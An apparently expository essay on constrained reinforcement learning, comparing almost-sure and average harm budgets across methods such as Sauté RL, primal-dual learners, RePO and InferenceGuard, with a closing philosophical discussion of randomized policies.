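A policy that depends only on the current state is not enough. On the chain, an agent that goes left with probability $x$ at every step exceeds a threshold of 5 with probability $x^6$. This probability is zero only when $x=0$, so the agent must leave at once and earn nothing, whereas the counting policy earns 5.

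McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy without a record of past costs can do arbitrarily badly even with one state, two actions and two steps. For example, suppose total damage must never exceed one unit, and the first step does one unit of damage half the time, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can do nothing or take an action that earns 100 and does one unit of damage. If it knows whether the first step did damage, it can take the 100 whenever the first step was harmless, for an average reward of 50. Otherwise, it must always do nothing at the second step.

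### The minimal budget

An agent that tracks its remaining budget must also know how much of it each action might eventually use up. Castellano and colleagues show how to compute this when each step does either one unit of damage or none. The remaining budget starts at $\xi$ and falls by one whenever damage occurs. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the minimal budget $k_*(s,a)$ is the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take $a$ and still be certain of staying within budget, provided it acts carefully afterwards.

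The minimal budget satisfies

$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0}\Big[d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big],$$

where $d(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the move to $s'$ can do damage and 0 if it can't. The formula takes a maximum over next states because the agent can't choose where it ends up and has to be ready for the worst. It takes a minimum over next actions because the agent does choose those. Probabilities matter only in so far as they are zero or not, so damage that occurs once in a billion steps counts as much as damage that always occurs.

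Once the agent knows $k_*$, it discards every action whose minimal budget exceeds what it has left. Castellano and colleagues prove that any policy that uses only the remaining actions satisfies the constraint. The agent can then solve the problem as an ordinary unconstrained MDP.

To find $k_*$, the agent sets all values to zero and applies the right-hand side of the formula repeatedly until nothing changes. On the chain, the first round gives 1 for left and 0 for right, and the second round changes nothing. With a threshold of 5, the agent may go left while it has at least one unit remaining, so the best policy goes left five times and then right. $k_*$ does not depend on the threshold, so the same values work for any threshold.

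The starting point matters because the formula has many solutions, since adding the same constant to every value gives another one. If the iteration started from 3 instead of 0, it would settle on 4 for left and 3 for right, and the agent would needlessly stop after two lefts. Castellano and colleagues prove that starting from 0 always leads to the true minimal budget.

The chain is too simple to show how the calculation accounts for future damage. Suppose it also has a door. Going through the door is harmless, but the door leads to a corridor where the agent can only walk forward for three steps. Each step does one unit of damage, and the agent earns 20 at the end.

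| Round | Left | Right | Door | First corridor step | Second corridor step | Third corridor step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The fifth round does not change the result. With a threshold of 5, the best policy goes left twice and then takes the door, which earns 22 and does exactly 5 units of damage. Checking only the damage of the next step would allow an agent to enter the corridor after five lefts.

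The values approach $k_*$ from below, so stopping early is unsafe. After two rounds, the door appears to need only one unit. An agent that relied on this value would go left four times, take the door and finish with 7 units of damage. If an action can lead to endless damage, its value never stops rising. The operator can stop updating that value once it passes the threshold, because the agent is not allowed to take the action.

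### Learning which transitions are possible

The iteration needs a list of the transitions that can occur, but not their probabilities. Castellano and colleagues suggest trying every action in every state $N$ times and recording each outcome that appears. If a transition has probability at least $\mu$, the chance of missing it in $N$ tries is at most $(1-\mu)^N\le e^{-\mu N}$. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are at most $2|S|^2|A|$ transitions to find, counting harmful and harmless versions separately. The list is therefore complete with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

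$$N\ge\frac{1}{\mu}\log\frac{2|S|^2|A|}{\delta}.$$

For 100 states, 4 actions and $\delta=0.01$, the logarithm is about 15.9.

| Rarest possible transition ($\mu$) | Samples per state and action | Samples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1,600 | about 640,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 160,000 | about 64 million |
| 1 in a million | about 16 million | about 6.4 billion |

Castellano and colleagues conclude that the agent can learn the minimal budget from very few samples, because it only has to detect transitions. They contrast this with learning a nearly optimal policy, which takes a number of samples that grows with the square of the required precision. The comparison is fair when every possible transition is reasonably common. But people usually insist on probability one because they fear rare disasters, and the method needs an enormous amount of data to detect those. Increasing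 the confidence by reducing $\delta$ from 1% to one in a million, by contrast, raises the number of samples by only about 60%.

The user also has to know $\mu$ in advance and can't determine it from the samples, because a transition that never appears in the data may be impossible or just rare. Suppose an action causes damage once in a million tries and the user assumes that $\mu=0.01$. After 1,600 tries, the chance of having seen the damage is about 0.16%, so the method will almost certainly list the action as harmless, and the agent may then take it in every run.

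Even with the right $\mu$, a guarantee with $\delta=0.01$ allows up to a 1% chance that the list is incomplete and the resulting policy unsafe. This chance doesn't apply separately to each run, because an incomplete list affects every run of the policy. Castellano and colleagues' experiments don't test any of this, since they compare policies on the chain, where the optimal policy is already known.

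The sampling step tries harmful actions, thousands of times each in this example, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real robot. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) instead lets the agent learn from its own mistakes, for the case where the threshold is zero and any damage ends the run. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, all starting at 0. When an action does damage, its entry changes to minus infinity and the agent never takes it again in that state. An action also becomes forbidden if it leads to a state where every action is forbidden, so the agent gradually learns to turn back before it is trapped.

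They tested this in a small maze where hitting a wall counts as damage. The shortest path runs through a narrow corridor in which two of the four actions hit a wall. Over 1,000 training runs for each method, their agents learned to reach the goal about as quickly as agents trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm. The number of collisions levelled off for their agents, whereas the Q-learning agents kept hitting walls. The Q-learning agents also received a reward of minus infinity for a collision, but they explored by choosing a random action 10% of the time, including actions they already knew to be harmful. The improvement therefore comes from no longer exploring known dangers. Both kinds of agent still have to hit a wall to discover it. In the maze, each harmful action does damage once before their agents drop it, but if an action does damage only once in a million tries, an agent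 will take it a million times on average before learning that it is harmful.

An agent that learns from existing records can avoid causing further damage during training. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) takes this approach, adding the remaining budget to the state and determining which states are safe for each budget. But records can have the same problem, because they may not contain the rare transitions that matter.

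### Sauté RL

Tables of states and actions are impractical for robots with continuous positions and speeds. In *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) adapt the idea to such problems. Their agent minimizes a task cost $c$ while keeping a total safety cost, discounted by $\gamma$ per step, within a budget $\xi$.

They add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. It starts at $z_0=\xi$, and after a step with safety cost $l$ it becomes

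$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-l(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for discounting. Safety costs can't be negative, so once $z_t$ falls below zero it stays there. They then replace the task cost with

$$\tilde c_n(s_t,z_t,a_t)=\begin{cases}c(s_t,a_t) & \text{if } z_t\ge 0,\\ n & \text{if } z_t<0.\end{cases}$$

If $n$ is infinite, any policy that might exceed the budget has an infinite expected cost. Sootla and colleagues prove that if an optimal policy for this problem has a finite cost, it is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint.

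Both changes affect only the environment, so a developer can add them as a wrapper and leave the learning algorithm as it is. Sootla and colleagues did this with five existing algorithms. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds and, for nearly all the algorithms, tested every resulting policy in 100 runs. They reported the whole distribution of safety costs, including outliers, rather than just the average.

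On a task in which a pendulum must swing upright without spending too long at certain angles, none of the policies trained with the wrapper exceeded the budget in any test run, while policies trained with an expected-cost constraint sometimes did. Sootla and colleagues describe their policies as safe with probability one, but the tests can't establish this, because a policy that violates the constraint in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a violation.

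In their double-pendulum task, cautious and dangerous runs offset each other even though the environment was deterministic. Two established methods for expected-cost constraints learned to prioritize the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The safety cost met the budget on average but varied widely between runs, and in some runs it was about as high as for a policy trained without a constraint. The varying starting position had the same effect as choosing at random between a cautious and a dangerous policy before each run.

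Results on this task also confirmed that the agent needs to know its remaining budget. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state but kept the penalty, the agent became too cautious, left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. Removing it made little difference on the single pendulum, because every run started from nearly the same position and the remaining budget at any given time was similar across runs.

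The results were less clear-cut on Safety Gym, where the agent has to process dozens of sensor readings. A few runs exceeded the budget even with the wrapper, although the expected-cost methods exceeded it far more often. The comparison puts those methods at a disadvantage, because the budget was the average safety cost of an unconstrained policy. That policy already satisfied the expected-cost constraint, so the constraint created little pressure to reduce violations. Sootla and colleagues also tried limiting the average cost of the worst 1% of runs, which came close to their method on Safety Gym but failed on a robot-arm task.

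Putting the budget in the state lets an operator change it later. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100, and it stayed within budgets of 40, 60 and 80 without further training. Sauté RL does nothing to prevent violations during training. A follow-up method, Simmer, adjusts the budget during training, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reports that this made exploration safer in experiments.

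### What a finite penalty allows

Learning algorithms can't handle infinite costs, so $n$ has to be finite in practice. The almost-sure constraint then becomes a finite penalty for exceeding the budget, and the agent may exceed the budget when the gain outweighs the penalty.

Suppose a shortcut saves 10 units of task cost but exceeds the budget with probability $q$, with 20 steps left in the run. Ignoring discounting and the small task costs that the penalty replaces, the expected penalty is $20nq$. For $n=200$, the value that Sootla and colleagues used for the double pendulum, this is less than 10 whenever $q$ is below 0.25%. If the shortcut exceeded the budget in one run in 1,000, for example, the agent would therefore take it in every run. This policy involves no lottery, but it still violates the almost-sure constraint, and nobody chose the rate at which it does so.

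| Probability of exceeding the budget | Penalty needed to deter the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 in a million | 500,000 |

In a finite problem, a large enough penalty deters every violation, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies on the budget-augmented state, so the unsafe ones have a smallest probability of exceeding the budget. This probability can be arbitrarily close to zero in a continuous problem, so there may be no finite penalty that is large enough. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal cost approaches the right value as the penalty $n$ grows, but acknowledge that the policy for a large $n$ may not always be a good approximation.

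Raising $n$ also makes training harder. In their tests, increasing $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more outliers again. They attribute the increase in outliers to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs were between 0 and 1, and note that the differences were small.

The penalty also does not depend on how far the agent exceeds the budget. Once $z_t$ is negative, the agent receives a penalty of $n$ at every step, whatever it does. Unless it can end the run early, it has no reason to limit further damage, much like the fishery policy that takes the remaining stock once a collapse is likely.

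### Constraints that must hold throughout a run

The almost-sure constraint restricts the total cost at the end of a run, while the anytime constraints that McMahan and Zhu study restrict the running total at every step. If costs are never negative, the two are the same, because the running total can't fall. They differ when the agent can recover some of the cost. For example, a car that refuels on the way may finish a journey with acceptable net fuel use even though it ran out halfway.

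*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* treats these and the other common constraints with a single method. At each step, the agent splits its remaining budget $b$ among the possible next states, giving $b_{s'}$ to state $s'$. The two rules for splitting are

$$\text{expected cost: } c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b_{s'}\le b, \qquad \text{almost sure: } c(s,a)+\max_{s':\,P(s'\mid s,a)>0} b_{s'}\le b .$$

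Suppose a harmless first step leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and the budget is 5 units of damage. An expected-cost constraint lets the agent do 10 units in one room if it does none in the other. An almost-sure constraint limits it to 5 in each room, however little it does in the other.

Almost-sure constraints make the problem harder to solve. McMahan and Zhu show that it is NP-hard even if the agent may randomize, by encoding the knapsack problem with one item per step. Randomizing no longer lets the agent take part of an item, as it did under an expected-cost budget.

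For a fixed number of constraints and costs of moderate size, the 2025 algorithm finds a policy in polynomial time that earns at least the optimal reward but may exceed each budget by a small amount $\epsilon$. With one constraint, the bound on its running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states and with $1/\epsilon^3$. In a test on knapsack problems, its solutions almost always stayed within the budget. McMahan's 2024 algorithm instead gives up a little reward to keep within the budget, which is usually the better choice for a single limit on harm.

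An operator could run the newer algorithm with a budget of $\xi-\epsilon$, so that the total cost stays within $\xi$ even with the overshoot. But McMahan and Zhu show that under an anytime constraint, a slight change in the budget can cause a large drop in reward. On the chain with the door, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.9 reduces the best reward from 20 to 2, because taking the corridor would now exceed the threshold. Under an expected-cost constraint, the agent could still take the door in most runs, and its average reward would fall only slightly.

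### When no policy qualifies

Suppose a vehicle has to drive past a cliff, and random errors push it sideways. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a vehicle one metre from the edge goes over with a probability of about $10^{-23}$ at each step. The probability is still above zero at two metres, and even at ten. An almost-sure ban on falling therefore rules out every route past the cliff, and treats a route one metre from the edge the same as a route one centimetre from it. The driver's two routes both sometimes fail, so an almost-sure constraint would exclude both, and the driver would have to stay at home, if that were an option.

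Sootla and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a policy with a finite cost. With an infinite penalty, every route past the cliff has infinite cost, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. A finite penalty lets it choose, but makes falling a finite cost that gains elsewhere can outweigh. Their other theoretical conditions do allow normally distributed noise.

An engineer can assume that the error never exceeds, say, half a metre. The vehicle can then pass one metre from the drop, and the guarantee holds if the assumption is true. Sampling would lead to the same result but leave the assumption unstated, since no feasible number of samples would include a fall from one metre away. The alternative is a chance constraint with a very small risk bound, which again permits a lottery that sometimes runs a dangerous policy.

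### The full allowance in every run

Even if some policy satisfies the constraint, a positive threshold still allows a lot of harm. On the chain with a threshold of 5, the optimal policy does 5,000 units of damage over 1,000 runs, as much as the coin policy and the lottery policy each do on average. The almost-sure constraint prevents runs with 100 units of damage, but it doesn't reduce the total. Whenever damage brings reward, the agent has an incentive to do as much damage as the threshold allows.

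It may also use the whole budget at once. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a separate limit for each step, calculated from the remaining budget, the number of steps left and other information. If the policy proposes an action that would exceed the limit, the system changes the action before the agent takes it. This spreads the damage over the run, but the total can still reach the full budget.

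An operator who wants less harm on average can lower the threshold or add an expected-cost budget. Suppose the chain has an almost-sure threshold of 5 and an expected-damage budget of 2.5. The best deterministic policy goes left twice and earns 2. A randomized policy can earn 2.5 by tossing a fair coin between two lefts and three, or between none and five. Randomizing helps again, but the lottery policy's component with 100 lefts is no longer allowed at any weight, because every component has to stay within 5.

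## Mixtures that arise during training: offsetting harm across episodes and prompts

In the cases so far, a planner that knew the problem chose the mixture and computed its weights. A learning agent can produce a mixture unintentionally by switching between dangerous and cautious policies as it trains. Its average cost across episodes, the individual runs that make up training, then meets the budget even though its policy exceeds the budget in many of them.

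### How the penalty rate swings

Most learning algorithms for large CMDPs are primal-dual methods, which adjust the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, describe the standard version. In each episode the learner shifts probability towards actions that score well on reward minus penalty. It also updates the multiplier $\lambda$ by

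$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(C(\pi_k)-\xi)\},$$

where $C(\pi_k)$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$, $\xi$ is the budget and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises after a policy that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it.

The driver with the 1% limit was indifferent between the two routes at a price of 10. Suppose the driver starts at a price of 9, always takes the better route at the current price, and uses a step size of 4. At 9 the driver takes B, whose failure rate exceeds the limit by half a percentage point, so the price rises by 2, to 11. At 11 the driver takes A, whose failure rate is half a percentage point below the limit, so the price returns to 9. The driver alternates between the routes forever, with an average travel cost of 15 and an average failure rate of 1%, the same as with the fair coin.

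If the limit is 0.6%, a trip on B raises the price nine times as much as a trip on A lowers it. In the long run the driver takes B on one trip in ten, which again matches B's weight in the optimal mixture. A smaller step size doesn't stop the switching. Under the earlier limit, with a step of 0.4, the price moves between 9.9 and 10.1, but the driver still changes route on every trip.

In a primal-dual method the policy changes gradually, so the probability of taking B would drift above and below one half instead of jumping. Müller and colleagues explain that the standard method oscillates around the optimum in this way, and that only the mixture of all the policies it passes through is guaranteed to converge. In their simulations, a larger step size made the oscillations faster, but no step size made them smaller.

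When training ends, engineers normally use the final policy, but the guarantees cover the mixture, as *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out. The final policy could break the budget. To run the mixture instead, an engineer would have to store every policy and draw one at random for each run, and the budget would hold only on average over that draw. With one budget, two well-chosen policies from the stored set would do at least as well as the full mixture, so the engineer would need to keep only those two but would still have to choose between them at random.

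### Four episodes

The usual way to measure safety during training is to add up how far each policy is over or under the budget. Müller and colleagues call this the weak measure. Their strong measure counts only the episodes that exceed the budget:

$$\text{weak: }\sum_k \big(C(\pi_k)-\xi\big),\qquad \text{strong: }\sum_k \max\{0,\;C(\pi_k)-\xi\}.$$

The table compares the alternating driver with one who flips a biased coin and takes B with probability 90%, then 30%, 60% and 45%, gradually approaching the right value. The entries are percentage points of failure above the 1% limit.

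| Episode | Alternating driver | Settling driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Weak total | 0 | 0.25 |
| Strong total | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The alternating driver looks perfect on the weak measure, and better than the driver who is actually converging. Over 1,000 episodes, the alternating driver's weak total is zero, but the strong total reaches 250 percentage points, or 2.5 more expected failures on the trips along B than the limit allows. Travel cost cancels in the same way, because B's is 5 below the optimal average and A's is 5 above it.

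The strong measure still averages over the policy's own randomness. A driver who tosses a fair coin before every trip has a strong total of zero, yet takes B as often as the alternating driver. Under this measure, episodes can't offset each other, but the possible outcomes of a coin toss within one episode still can. The coin toss is the optimal policy in this problem, so a learner that stops oscillating and converges to the optimum ends up tossing the coin.

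### Damping the oscillations

Müller and colleagues stop the oscillations by adding two terms to the Lagrangian, both with a small weight $\tau$. One rewards the policy for being random and the other pulls the multiplier $\lambda$ towards zero. With the first term, the driver takes B with probability $1/(1+e^{(\lambda-10)/\tau})$. For $\tau=1$, this is 73% at $\lambda=9$, 50% at $\lambda=10$ and 27% at $\lambda=11$. Every value of $\lambda$, including 10, now has a single best policy.

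With the second term, the multiplier stops changing when $C(\pi)-\xi=\tau\lambda$, so the resulting policy exceeds the budget by $\tau\lambda$. With $\tau=0.01$ and $\lambda$ near 10, the driver would fail about 1.1% of the time instead of 1%. Reducing $\tau$ shrinks this error but slows convergence.

This trade-off makes the guarantee weak. Over $K$ episodes, the bound on the strong total grows like $K^{0.93}$, so the bound on the average violation per episode falls only like $K^{-0.07}$. Halving the per-episode bound takes more than 10,000 times as many episodes. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the settings in their theorem are too pessimistic and tuned them by hand for their simulations.

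Those simulations used a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps. The reward was made to conflict with the constraint, since otherwise a policy could easily satisfy both. The standard method kept violating the constraint throughout the run, while the new method's oscillations died down. The standard method did better on the weak measure, as the alternating driver does in the table. This is good evidence that the weak measure can rank learners in the wrong order, though such a small problem can't show how large the oscillations are in practice.

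Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, add a safety margin that shrinks over time. A driver with a 1% limit might first aim for 0.7% and relax this target as the estimates improve. The strong measure requires the margin to cover the learner's error in each episode, whereas covering the total error would be enough on the weak measure. Zuo and colleagues therefore let the margin shrink no faster than the errors.

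The bound on the strong total grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes $T$. If the total is at most $V$, no more than $V/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$ or more. In exchange, the agent gives up reward. The bound on its total shortfall grows like $T^{5/6}$, so halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 64 times as many episodes. Some other methods have a total shortfall that grows only like $\sqrt T$, but their policies need not converge.

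For an agent that can evaluate policies exactly, Lu and colleagues prove faster convergence of the final policy. Their primal-dual method needs a number of updates proportional to $\epsilon^{-3.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the error below $\epsilon$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. In the corresponding result of Müller and colleagues, for runs of fixed length, the number grows as $\epsilon^{-10}$, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many. Unlike several earlier results, the new one doesn't require every state to be a possible starting state. The method returns a single policy, so there is no need to draw from stored earlier policies, but this policy is still randomized.

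*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes the strong measure from a requirement that every episode be safe. Some learners are designed only to be safe on average, which is a weaker goal.

### A warehouse robot that changes its route

*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) simulates a robot crossing a warehouse on a 20-by-20 grid. The robot can drive through a zone where people pick goods or take a longer route around the edge. It sometimes slips sideways, and contact with a moving obstacle ends the run. The safety budget limits the probability of contact per run.

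DORA-S, a learner from Arief and colleagues, plans each run with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. It adds a penalty for risky cells and adjusts the penalty rate after every run, based on whether a contact occurred. With a budget of 0.20, a run with a contact raises the rate four times as much as a run without one lowers it. Apart from the effect of the limits set on the rate, it therefore stays level on average only if contacts happen in a fifth of runs.

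Arief and colleagues tested budgets from 0.30 down to 0.02, with 800 runs on each of ten versions of the warehouse. The average contact rate was 0.268 at the loosest budget and 0.011 at the tightest, compared with 0.307 for a robot without a constraint. The average travel cost rose from 22.41 to 33.99. They say that the robot meets the budget only on average over time. At intermediate budgets, individual versions could exceed the budget even though the average over all ten did not.

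At budgets of 0.20 and 0.10, DORA-S had a lower expected cost than the best deterministic policy found within the budget (25.49 against 29.35, or 13% lower). The paper gives only this pair of numbers for both budgets without specifying which it belongs to, but a rough calculation suggests 0.20. If the route through the picking zone has an expected cost of about 22.4, the average at the loosest budget, then an average of 25.49 means taking the longer route in about 44% of runs. The other 56% would have a contact rate of about 0.307. Even if the longer route were completely safe, the overall rate would be at least 0.17, which exceeds the 0.10 budget.

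Arief and colleagues explain the saving by the lack of any deterministic route with a contact rate near 0.15. A deterministic policy has to take a much safer and longer route, while DORA-S switches between two routes and achieves a contact rate between theirs. As with every mixture that beats the best permitted deterministic policy, one of the two routes exceeds the budget on its own. The saving may be overstated, as in Ono and colleagues' grid example, because Arief and colleagues also found the deterministic policy by searching over penalty rates.

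### Mixing in a known safe policy

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, object to letting episodes offset each other. They write that in autonomous driving, avoiding a collision does not "repair" an earlier crash. With high probability, their algorithm S-OPS keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget, even at the start of training, when the agent knows very little.

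The agent must begin with one policy that it knows to be strictly within the budget, such as doing nothing, and must know that policy's expected cost $\beta$. Before each episode it draws at random between this policy and a more ambitious one that it wants to learn about. If $u$ is a pessimistic estimate of the ambitious policy's cost and $u$ exceeds the budget $\xi$, the agent runs the safe policy with probability

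$$w=\frac{u-\xi}{u-\beta},$$

which makes the average $w\beta+(1-w)u$ exactly equal to the budget. With several budgets, it uses the largest of the probabilities they require.

Suppose the driver knows that route A fails 0.5% of the time but knows nothing about B. The driver must allow for B always failing, which gives $w=99/99.5$, so B gets about one trip in 200. Once the driver can rule out a failure rate above 3% for B, B gets one trip in five. When the driver knows B's rate is 1.5%, the formula gives the fair coin.

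S-OPS thus meets the budget in every episode by drawing a policy at random each time. The constraint holds before the draw, but afterwards the agent may be running a policy that exceeds the budget by an amount unknown to it at the start. The objection about crashes applies here too, since a crash is no less harmful because the agent might have run the safe policy. Over many trips, a driver who uses the fair coin has as many failures on average as one who alternates between A and B, but nobody can tell in advance which of the coin user's trips will be dangerous.

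How fast the agent learns also depends on its known safe behaviour. The closer $\beta$ is to the budget, the less often the agent can try anything else. Stradi and colleagues prove that learning speed must depend on this gap to some degree if total violations are to stay small. If the agent starts without a safe policy, they propose a first phase of limited length to find one. The resulting substitute is itself a mixture, drawn uniformly from all the policies the agent tried in that phase, so some of its components may exceed the budget.

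*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also requires the expected cost to stay within the budget in every episode, but its agent doesn't choose randomly between policies. The agent keeps a collection of plausible models of how the robot and its surroundings behave, and accepts a deterministic policy only if it meets a slightly tightened budget in all of them. As the agent gathers data, the models' predictions converge, so it can accept riskier policies. The high-probability guarantee assumes that prior knowledge is good enough to certify at least one safe policy. Under this rule the driver would never take B, because B's failure rate of 1.5% is over the limit however well the driver knows B.

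### Language models with an average harm budget

Developers often fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that score well. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) credits Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF (2023) with turning RLHF into a constrained problem. Safe RLHF trains one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. It then uses a primal-dual method to train the language model to maximize average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below zero.

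An answer $y$ to prompt $x$ counts as safe if its harm score $C(x,y)$ is at or below zero. Because scores can be negative, a very safe answer can offset an unsafe one in the average. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation" and give the example of a model whose answers to two prompts score −10 and 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies the constraint, although the second answer is unsafe.

The credit looks especially undeserved given how developers train the harm model. In Peng and colleagues' formula, a score of $C$ corresponds to a probability of $e^C/(1+e^C)$ that a person would label the answer unsafe. This is 0.7% at −5 and 0.005% at −10. Moving an answer from −5 to −10 prevents almost no harm, but it gives enough credit to offset an answer with a score of 5, which a person would label unsafe 99.3% of the time.

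Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each score with $\max\{C(x,y),0\}$, so safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones. In the example, the scores become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the model fails the safety constraint. As with any zero budget on a nonnegative cost, an average of zero would mean that every answer is safe with probability one. During training, RePO divides each batch of answers into safe and unsafe ones. It trains only for helpfulness on the safe answers, and for both helpfulness and a lower harm score on the unsafe ones.

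Peng and colleagues applied RePO to two language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. In one experiment they started from a model whose average harm score was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Because the model already satisfied the average constraint, further training under that constraint left it prone to unsafe answers. Training under the new constraint reduced the number of unsafe answers. Peng and colleagues describe the result as safety for nearly all prompts and concede that finding a model that is safe on every prompt may be impossible. With any finite penalty, a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a small violation, as it could in Sauté RL.

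Safe answers can still offset harmful ones if a method applies its rectified penalty after averaging the scores. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) does this, so its penalty is zero whenever the average harm is within the budget. For scores of −10 and 5, its penalty would be zero, while RePO's would be positive. The paper acknowledges that its method enforces safety in expectation and not for each answer, but argues that constraining every possible answer would make training brittle. It also criticizes Lagrangian methods because their guarantees hold only on average, and a developer can't average the parameters of a large model to obtain the policy that the guarantee describes.

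### Tracking harm while the model writes

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) leave the model's parameters unchanged and control the answer as the model writes it. They give each answer its own harm budget, track how much of it remains, and penalize exceeding it, as in Sauté RL. Their harm scores can't be negative, so harmless text doesn't restore the budget.

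The InferenceGuard system generates several possible continuations and keeps the most promising. When the harm model can score only complete answers, a small additional network uses the language model's internal state and the remaining budget to predict how the answer will turn out. A safe answer to one prompt can't offset an unsafe answer to another, because each prompt has its own budget.

Ji and colleagues extend Sauté RL's theoretical guarantee, safety with probability one, to language models. In their tests, InferenceGuard gave safe answers 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B and 100% of the time with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. The working system can fall short of the guarantee, as it did with Alpaca-7B. It uses a finite penalty and compares a limited number of continuations, all of which may be unsafe. Both figures also depend on the harm model, because an answer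 it wrongly scores as harmless uses none of the budget.

### The prompt or the coin

An average harm budget lets low harm on some prompts offset high harm on others, even if the language model never makes a random choice. The prompt acts like the starting position in the double-pendulum task, where the agent was careful from some positions and reckless from others. A developer could also randomize deliberately, for instance by sending each request at random to a cautious or a permissive version of the model. Either arrangement meets the budget if its average harm is low enough.

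Suppose two prompts are equally common. One model always answers the first with a harm score of −10 and the second with a score of 5. Another tosses a fair coin for each request, regardless of the prompt, to decide whether its answer will score −10 or 5. A third model's answers always score −1.

| Model | Average over all answers | Average for each prompt | Every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the second prompt | −2.5, passes | −10 and 5, fails | fails |
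| Fair coin on both prompts | −2.5, passes | −2.5 and −2.5, passes | fails |
| Always slightly safe | −1, passes | −1 and −1, passes | passes |

A constraint on the average for each prompt would thus stop prompts from offsetting each other but would still allow the coin flip. RePO's constraint is stricter because it applies to every answer the model might give. Forbidding random choices would rule out the coin flip but not the model that is always unsafe on the second prompt.

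The two arrangements also differ in how users' choice of prompts affects safety. In the first, the second prompt always gets an unsafe answer, so anyone who wants one can send that prompt. The average holds only for the mix of prompts used in training, and the model exceeds the budget if more than two-thirds of requests use the second prompt.

When a random draw chooses which version answers each request, the mix of prompts doesn't change the average, but a user can repeat a request until the dangerous version answers. If each request independently has a 1% chance of going to that version, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of reaching it at least once, and one who asks 300 times has a 95% chance. The developer could prevent this by drawing once per user and keeping the result, but then 1% of users would get the dangerous version for every request.

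## Arguments for and against accepting the mixture

A developer who permanently gives a random 1% of users the dangerous version can tell them that everyone had the same 99% chance of getting the safe one. Those users can reply that the developer knew which version it was sending them. Philosophers have discussed similar disputes, mostly about doctors, judges and vaccines. Their arguments need some adjusting here because an operator who randomizes creates the uncertainty, while in most of the philosophers' cases it already exists.

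### The coin and the ice

One defence of the mixture is that the coin is just another source of chance. Hidden ice on a road could produce the same travel costs and failures as the driver's fair coin, with the same probabilities.

1. Whether a choice is permissible depends only on its possible outcomes and their probabilities.
2. The icy road and the coin have the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities.
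3. The icy road is permissible, since it fails only 1% of the time.
4. Therefore the coin is permissible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists the opening claim, under the name stochasticism, among the axioms of expected utility theory. This theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted average. But the entry allows an outcome to include the act itself and the agent's motives. An opponent can therefore accept the axiom but argue that a crash on ice is a different outcome from a crash on a route that a program chose despite classifying it as too dangerous. The opponent then has to explain why that difference matters, because if any difference could count, the axiom would rule out almost nothing.

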